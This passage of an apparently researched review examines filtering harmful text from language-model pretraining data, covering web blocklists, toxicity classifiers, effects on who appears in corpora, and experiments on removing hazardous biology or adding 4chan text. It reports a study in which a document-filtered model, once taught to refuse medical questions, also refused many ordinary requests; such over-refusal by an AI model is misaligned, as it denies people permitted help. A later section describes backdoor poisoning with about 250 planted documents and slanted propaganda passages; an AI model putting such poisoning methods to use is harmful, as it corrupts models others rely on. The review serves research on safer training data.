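Filtering by address takes very little computation. In *Olmo 3*, it removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool, and took 1.7% of the time spent on the early filters. The filter that removed documents in other languages removed 2.4% of the pool and took 14.3% of the time.

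### Blocklists in newer corpora

Filters that block web addresses are still common. *FineWeb2* starts from the pages that passed FineWeb's blocklist of adult sites, before they were separated by language, so one list covers every language in the corpus. Olmo 3's team used lists of banned words from both FineWeb and RefinedWeb.

Two corpora from 2026 were also filtered by web address. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) removed pages from adult domains before analysing any text. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) used UT1, including its advertising and fake-news categories, to filter data for a small German model. UT1 can therefore cover more kinds of harm than RefinedWeb's builders chose, but only on sites already on its list.

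Developers also block websites for reasons unrelated to harm. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a list of news outlets, broadcasters and academic publishers, including the BBC and *Nature*, that its developers excluded to avoid copyrighted text. Such exclusions remove reputable news on top of what is lost when sites block crawlers.

Developers rarely report using website blocklists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their training data, and found blocklists only for Falcon. They listed ten models whose reports mentioned no filtering of harmful content, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that recent reports tended to describe filtering more vaguely than earlier ones.

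The survey probably understates how many models train on text filtered by a blocklist, because developers often reuse a corpus that others have filtered. Gold and colleagues, for example, took their English text from DataComp-LM, whose pipeline includes the same kind of address filter as Olmo 3's.

### Harmful pages that remain

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Microsoft researchers measured how much harmful text remains in filtered corpora. They used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb for five kinds of harm. They called a page "toxic" if it promoted the harm and "topical" if it discussed a harmful subject without promoting it, as a news report or a medical article might. The table shows the share of toxic pages.

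| Kind of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Misinformation and radicalisation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Sexual content is less than half as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, but the overall share of toxic pages is nearly the same. Pages that are toxic for other reasons make up 3.0% of FineWeb, compared with 1.9% of Common Crawl.

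Harmful pages made up a larger share of the text after FineWeb's filtering because the filters removed so much other text, including many shopping pages. Suppose the filters cut a million pages to 100,000. At the rates in the table, the number of toxic pages about self-harm would fall from 9,000 to 1,600, even though their share nearly doubled. The share matters more for training than the number, because a developer who needs a certain number of tokens replaces what the filters removed with more filtered text.

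The blocklist probably explains only part of the fall in sexual content. If RefinedWeb's list matched 0.73% of pages and 2.2% of pages were sexually toxic, the list could have caught at most a third of the toxic pages. Olmo 3's address filters, which removed 0.9% of pages, could have caught at most about two fifths. These limits are rough because the samples come from different snapshots and languages, but filters on form and quality must also have removed a lot of pornography.

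Pornography should be unusually easy to block by source because many websites publish little else, but the adult section of the list still has 4.5 million entries, far more than "a few sources". Corpus builders can use such a long list only because people had already compiled it for schools. The 390 entries for hate and racism probably cover at most a small part of the blogs and comment pages where Nikolaev and Mattheis found extremist text in Dolma.

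### Classifier errors

A document classifier can remove one hateful page and keep the rest of the website, but only if it recognises the page as hateful. The Microsoft researchers checked GPT-4o's accuracy against 491 web pages labelled by two experts. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It did worse on hate and violence, where it found 61% of the toxic pages and was right about 73% of those it flagged.

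GPT-4o would be expensive to run on billions of pages, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller model, HarmFormer. They tested it on other pages that GPT-4o had labelled:

| Kind of harm | Toxic pages found | Flagged pages that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 44% | 59% |
| Misinformation and radicalisation | 57% | 64% |
| Illegal activities | 75% | 77% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
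| Sexual content | 88% | 92% |

HarmFormer is therefore most useful for sexual content, which blocklists already cover best, and for self-harm, which RefinedWeb's list doesn't cover. It is least accurate on hate and violence. At these rates, in a corpus of a billion pages with 3 million hateful ones, it would remove about 1.3 million of the hateful pages and miss the other 1.7 million. It would also remove about 900,000 pages that aren't hateful. In practice it could remove more pages by mistake, because the researchers reduced the proportion of safe pages in the test set.

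Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that reported a hateful statement or violent act without endorsing it. In FineWeb, 3.5% of pages are topical ones about hate and violence, and 0.3% are toxic ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the topical pages would remove 0.175% of all pages, which is more than half the toxic share. A model would then learn less about extremism from journalists and historians.

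Even classifiers that only score quality can remove useful text by mistake. *MoganBERT-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish corpus whose builders wanted to discard gambling, adult and advertising pages. At the threshold they first tried, most documents in one discarded group were genuine news, recipes and other articles, and the builders restored the whole group. Searches for suspicious words such as "bet" also matched ordinary ones such as "betondan" ("from concrete").

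### Searching a filtered corpus

Word searches of newer corpora return both harmful and harmless pages, as the search of C4 for "swastika" did. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb2, as filtered for a Swiss language model, and found many matches for slurs and other offensive terms. The top results for a German phrase meaning roughly "shut your trap" included a parody encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it.

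They also searched parts of an English corpus of FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated at least somewhat educational. The top five results for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism" included a page that promoted the claim and one that answered the question with a plain "No". Another was on Infowars, a conspiracy website, but carried an Associated Press report about families suing over the supposed link. FineWeb's blocklist targets adult sites, so it had let Infowars through. Blocking Infowars would have removed this news report, while filtering out pages with the phrase would have removed those that rejected the claim.

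Altemir Marinas and colleagues didn't estimate what proportion of the matches were harmful. Their index can find known phrases across a whole corpus, including rare ones that a random sample would miss, but someone still has to read the results to judge whether they are harmful.

### Cost and consistency

Classifying documents takes more computation than checking their web addresses, but how much more depends on the classifier. Gowtham and colleagues timed two kinds on 100 billion tokens. A simple model that counts words and short phrases took half an hour, while a neural network with 110 million parameters, somewhat smaller than HarmFormer's 149 million, took 21.5 hours.

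Anyone with a blocklist can check whether it includes a particular website and get the same answer. A classifier's results depend heavily on the model. When the Microsoft researchers gave their prompt to other models, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages, Gemma 2 found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. They had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, which helps explain the gap, but a developer who switched models would need to check the filter again.

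A blocklist also works in any language, while a classifier has to be trained on each one. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini trained a separate classifier for toxic Portuguese text. HarmFormer's developers tested it only on English.

But blocklists miss new websites and harmful comments on ordinary ones. Language models could help with new websites. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) concluded that models can label whole websites at an acceptable cost, and used the method to identify pornographic sites among the 10,000 most popular. That is a tiny fraction of the 33.6 million domains in the June 2026 crawl, and extremist blogs are unlikely to be popular. Labelling whole sites also doesn't help with hateful comments under a newspaper article, because the site would still be labelled as a newspaper.

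A developer can reduce the errors of word lists without using a neural network. C4's builders removed any page with even one listed word. Gold and colleagues used a similar list but removed a page only if more than 0.5% of its words were on it. A 1,000-word article could therefore contain five listed words and stay in the dataset, which protects long articles that quote an insult.

### Who disappears from the text

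Filters can also change which people appear in a model's training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, drawn from an August 2024 snapshot. They identified the people named in each document and used Wikidata, a public database, to find their gender and origin. They grouped these people into Western men, Western women, and men and women from formerly colonised countries or minorities ("post-colonial"). The table shows the share of each group's mentions that the filters removed.

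| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene words (C4's list) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
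| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Under each of the five filters aimed at harmful text, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share, partly because these filters remove pornography. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among their five most common occupations before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but point out that it leaves women with a smaller share of what remains.

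Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and, by these figures, 21.2% after the obscene-word filter, so most of the imbalance was already in the web text. The two similarity filters removed more mentions of men, and the one based on OpenWebText would raise women's share to about 25%.

The study counts only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't measure what happens to text written by ordinary members of a group. The effects on that text may be larger, judging by how much African American English and LGBTQ-related text C4's word filter removed. Word lists are also bad at separating reclaimed slurs from hateful ones. The five most common matches for the list of hateful terms included "married to" and "dykes", which some lesbians call themselves and which also means embankments.

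The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. The profanity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test a website blocklist, so their results can't show whether blocking by address would affect these groups less. Blocking by address doesn't depend on a writer's dialect, but a list that included a whole blogging platform would remove everything minority writers had posted there.

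### Training less on a suspicious source

Down-weighting is a compromise between blocking a website and keeping it. Suppose a blogging platform has a million pages, of which 1% are hateful. Blocking it removes 10,000 hateful pages and 990,000 harmless ones. Down-weighting it by training on a random fifth of its pages removes 8,000 hateful pages and 792,000 harmless ones.

Both options remove 99 harmless pages for every hateful one, so down-weighting is no better at separating hateful pages from harmless ones. Down-weighting could still be worthwhile if harmless pages are so similar that a model learns nearly as much from a fifth of them as from all of them. It would work poorly if a model could learn the harmful material from the remaining 2,000 pages.

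There is little direct evidence on this, because none of these corpora weights websites by how much harmful text they contain. The closest evidence comes from weighting documents by quality. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, repeating the best pages more often was about 10% more efficient than training equally on everything the developers kept. They measured efficiency by how well models predicted web text, so the result isn't evidence about harm.

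Quality scores may even increase the weight of harmful text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. The filter based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, which would raise their share of the text by about a quarter. A fluent extremist essay can score well on quality, so a developer who wants to reduce its weight needs a separate score for harm.

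### What the EU's disclosure rules would show

The EU's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

For a corpus like C4, with 15.7 million domains, the full list would have about 1.57 million names. It would include every domain with more than 100,000 tokens, which is only about the length of a novel, because the average domain in C4 supplied about 10,000 tokens and no more than a tenth of domains can have ten times the average. Outsiders could check the list for KiwiFarms or the main Pravda sites.

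A smaller company's list would cover far less, because C4's 1,000 largest domains held only 8% of its tokens. Even the full list could leave out up to 14.1 million domains, including any small blog with a few extremist essays. If a company listed blogspot.com as one domain, nobody could tell which of its blogs were in the corpus.

The template also ranks domains by their total amount of text, so it can't show how much of that text is harmful. The machinery manufacturer that is one of CulturaX's largest hosts of state-coordinated wording would not stand out on such a list. Companies also use the template to describe how they removed illegal content, but the description can be general, and a lot of extremist writing and propaganda is legal. Researchers would need access to the documents to find harmful text on small or unlikely websites.

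## Trained models: what changes when harmful documents are removed or added

Experiments comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered text have given different results for different kinds of harm. Filtering out documents on a hazardous subject can leave a model knowing little about it, but the model can still learn a lot if a small fraction of them remains. Filtering out toxic language makes a model less toxic at first, but can make the remaining toxicity harder to reduce later.

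### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed public test of removing harmful documents. They wanted to stop open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they worked with "proxy" knowledge, facts that are related to the dangerous ones but fairly harmless themselves. The public multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio covers these facts.

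Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model read thousands of relevant biology papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Any document with at least two of these terms went on to the next stage. The researchers call this list a blocklist, but it contains words, not websites.
2. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents scored the flagged documents and removed those above a threshold.

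The word list cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents, so the classifier only had to check the rest. Filtering with both stages throughout still added less than 1% to the training computation.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

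O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to reach the same total. The table shows how many questions the models answered correctly.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, model sees all four options | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
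| Hazard-related biology, model rates each option separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing among four options scores 25% on average. When the models rated each option separately, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. When the models saw all the options together, the filtered ones kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from clues in the options rather than knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, and the researchers removed only the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

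General ability barely changed, and nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain came from one reading test. The small change is reassuring because the filters made many mistakes. Even with the classifier, the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. But the general tests might not show whether a model had learned less about the pandemic.

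The researchers also had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information, then added these papers to the filtered text, hoping to suppress the real knowledge further. This didn't work, and the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test.

### Where the removed documents came from

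O'Brien and colleagues don't report which websites the removed documents came from. They break down the removals only for the final stage, and only by the collection each document came from. The vast majority of the documents removed in that stage came from a collection of scientific papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

A developer could drop that whole collection but would also lose its other science, and the researchers didn't test this. The final stage also accounted for only 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. The main stage used web pages from DataComp-LM, and the paper doesn't give the figures needed to calculate R(k) for them. The researchers withheld the removed documents as a precaution, which makes the calculation harder for anyone else.

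*Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence for filtering by document, but it leaves filtering by source untested.

### Can retraining restore the knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores.

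The filtered models could still answer a question if the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A chatbot that searches the web might find such a passage, so filtering its training data isn't enough to keep it from using the information. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with a helpful passage.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, argue that filtering delays a skill rather than preventing it. They point out that the biology retraining used only 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. In their own test, they removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered data that was equally good at predicting other text.

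The researchers then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text. It closed half the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. At first, 18% of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After further training on 13% as many tokens as in its original training, the figures were 37% and 41%.

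Only about 0.22% of the text in that 13% was Rust, so the model recovered most of the skill with an amount of Rust equal to about 0.03% of its original training text. That is less than the share of biology text in the other experiment, so the size of the retraining set alone doesn't explain why the biology models resisted retraining. The Rust model had also kept 3% of its Rust text, and the two studies used different retraining methods and tested different abilities.

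Someone trying to restore hazardous knowledge also has to find the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect.

### How much can remain?

Marosi and Antal also give a formula for how much a model learns from what a filter leaves behind. Suppose the filter keeps a share *f* of the relevant examples, so that a removal share of 90% means *f* is 0.1. The odds of a right answer are the probability that the model gets it right divided by the probability that it gets it wrong. The formula is

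odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) is for a model trained on all the relevant examples and odds(0) for a model trained on none. The comparison assumes that all the models are equally good at predicting other text. A model trained on none of the examples can still do better than guessing, because related text teaches it part of the skill.

As a made-up example, suppose a model trained on everything is right 90% of the time and a model trained on none of the examples is right 10% of the time. The formula then gives:

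| Share of relevant examples removed | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 17% |
| All | 10% |

Removing the first half of the examples lowers the chance by 8 percentage points, while removing the last tenth lowers it by 40. If harmful text worked the same way, blocking 1,000 hosts in CulturaX would have little effect on what a model learned, because it would remove at most about 48% of the state-scripted wording.

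The formula closely predicted how well small chess models got out of check and how well 7-billion-parameter models recalled capital cities. It needed adjusting for other skills. In most tests, the researchers kept the text but stopped the model from learning to predict particular words or moves. Removing whole chess games had a similar but slightly smaller effect. The researchers didn't test hate speech, propaganda or hazardous biology, so the table is only a rough guide to those.

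Even a perfect filter can leave a model with part of a skill. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody was in check. These models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies to a check in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. But the models trained without checks were much worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones.

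Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the computation.

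Token filtering can catch medical passages inside documents on other subjects. Radford and colleagues noticed in 2019 that GPT-2 had learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents, even though its training text was meant to be English. A document that a filter correctly classes as harmless overall can therefore still teach a model something the developer wanted to exclude.

### What toxicity filters cost

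Toxic language appears in many kinds of text, and removing it from training data may make a model less able to recognise it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, studied this trade-off by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources.

They scored documents with Perspective API and removed those above various thresholds. Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. They also affected performance on unrelated questions:

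| Documents removed from C4 | Share kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Some of the losses may come from having less text. But removing the *least* toxic 8% also left less text, and it improved the score. Filtering for quality made the models better at answering questions, but they also wrote more toxic text.

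### Adding 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text from one concentrated source, the anonymous forum 4chan, to the C4 dataset. They trained models with about a billion parameters, keeping the amount of C4 the same and raising 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

As expected, adding 4chan text, up to 20% of the training data, made the models more toxic before any correction. But several methods of reducing toxicity afterwards worked better on the models trained with 4chan text, especially when it made up 10% of the data. The table compares the 10% model with one trained only on C4. Scores range from 0 to 100, and lower is better. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished passages.

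| Correction | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

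"Steering" changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. The researchers found activity patterns in parts of the model that were associated with toxic text, and pushed the activity away from those patterns.

Li and colleagues think 4chan helped because the models learned a clearer concept of toxicity from it. A model represents far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their representations overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the representation of toxicity may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too. In a tiny artificial model, the researchers found that this overlap shrank as they added more examples of a rare pattern.

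The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Simple classifiers trained to detect toxic text from a model's internal activity were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate for a model trained with 25% 4chan data than for one trained only on C4. However, the 4chan model had more parts where the classifiers were especially accurate, and steering uses those parts.

The steering results also overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because medium and strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text more than the same settings damaged the C4 model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the C4 model. Compared at those settings, the 4chan model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Training on preferred answers is a fairer comparison, because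 it left the two models about equally good at predicting text, and the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests. After ordinary instruction tuning, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic on both tests.

A blocklist could exclude 4chan with a single entry, but this experiment isn't a good reason to leave it in. A 10% share is far higher than in a normal corpus, and the researchers started from C4, which had already lost every page with a listed obscene word. They didn't test the same amount of toxic text spread over many websites. A developer whose corpus already contains toxic text from thousands of sites might gain little from adding 4chan.

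O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why removal worked for biology but may backfire for toxicity. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a model can't easily work it out from other text, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request needs no such knowledge. They also tested models from another study whose developers had filtered out harmful text, and these didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The hypothesis fits both sets of results.

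### Planted documents and slanted text

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They reported that about 250 planted documents could compromise models across these sizes, even though those documents made up a much smaller share of the larger corpora.

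That figure applies to backdoors, in which someone deliberately trains a model to respond to a trigger with a chosen behavior. A few examples can be enough because the rest of the corpus probably contains nothing that teaches a different response to the trigger. Ordinary hateful or false text has no trigger and competes with many other documents on the same subject. The hypothetical blocklist described earlier would leave more than 150,000 harmful documents in Olmo 3's mix, 600 times the number in the backdoor experiments, but those documents wouldn't necessarily corrupt the model.

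Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment more relevant to propaganda in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models on text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and checked how often the models preferred the favoured company in comparisons that weren't in the training text. The table shows the results for their smallest and largest models.

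| Model and stage | No slanted text | 0.001% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| The same model after instruction tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| The same model after instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

One token in 100,000 was enough to shift the larger model noticeably, but most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning on text unrelated to the companies. The larger model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even this 0.001% share was about 520,000 tokens, made by repeating 40 short passages for each pair of companies.

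Graf and colleagues mixed the slanted text in throughout pretraining. Waight and colleagues instead gave Llama scripted news at the end of pretraining, and its answers about China remained more favourable after instruction tuning. The timing may explain part of the difference in results, but the models, subjects and amounts of text also differed.

### Removing whole sources

As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared a model trained after removing the most harmful websites from a corpus with one trained after removing individual harmful documents.

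The closest evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained a model without each group in turn. These are some of the results, relative to a model trained on the full corpus:

| Group removed | Share of corpus | Toxic output | Ability to identify toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
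| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

Removing the books made the model less toxic, while removing the social group barely changed its toxicity. Books had the most profane and sexual content, but also some of the best writing. A developer who chose sources by reputation might have kept the books and removed the social group instead. Removing Wikipedia made the model more toxic, presumably because the other sources then made up more of its training text.

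These groups are large collections, not individual websites, and the study didn't compare removing a group with removing only its toxic documents. The results show that removing a source can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from the source's name.

Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of general biology for the same loss of medical ability. When they later taught the models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on filtered documents also refused many ordinary requests, but the model trained with medical tokens removed did not.

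Removing a whole website might remove even more harmless text, especially if the site is a blogging platform. That loss may also matter more as developers run short of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) point out that filtering shrinks the corpus while larger models need ever more text. They also found no large amounts of the most misleading text in Common Crawl, such as false content that looks just like good writing. But they studied how junk affects pretraining, not whether models pick up hatred or propaganda.

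A direct test would need at least three models trained on the same number of tokens: one on the full corpus, one without the *k* worst websites, and one without the same number of harmful documents, chosen individually from across the corpus. If the second and third models behaved alike, it wouldn't matter which sites the remaining harmful documents came from. A fourth model, trained without randomly chosen websites of the same total size, would show how much of any change came from removing text in general.
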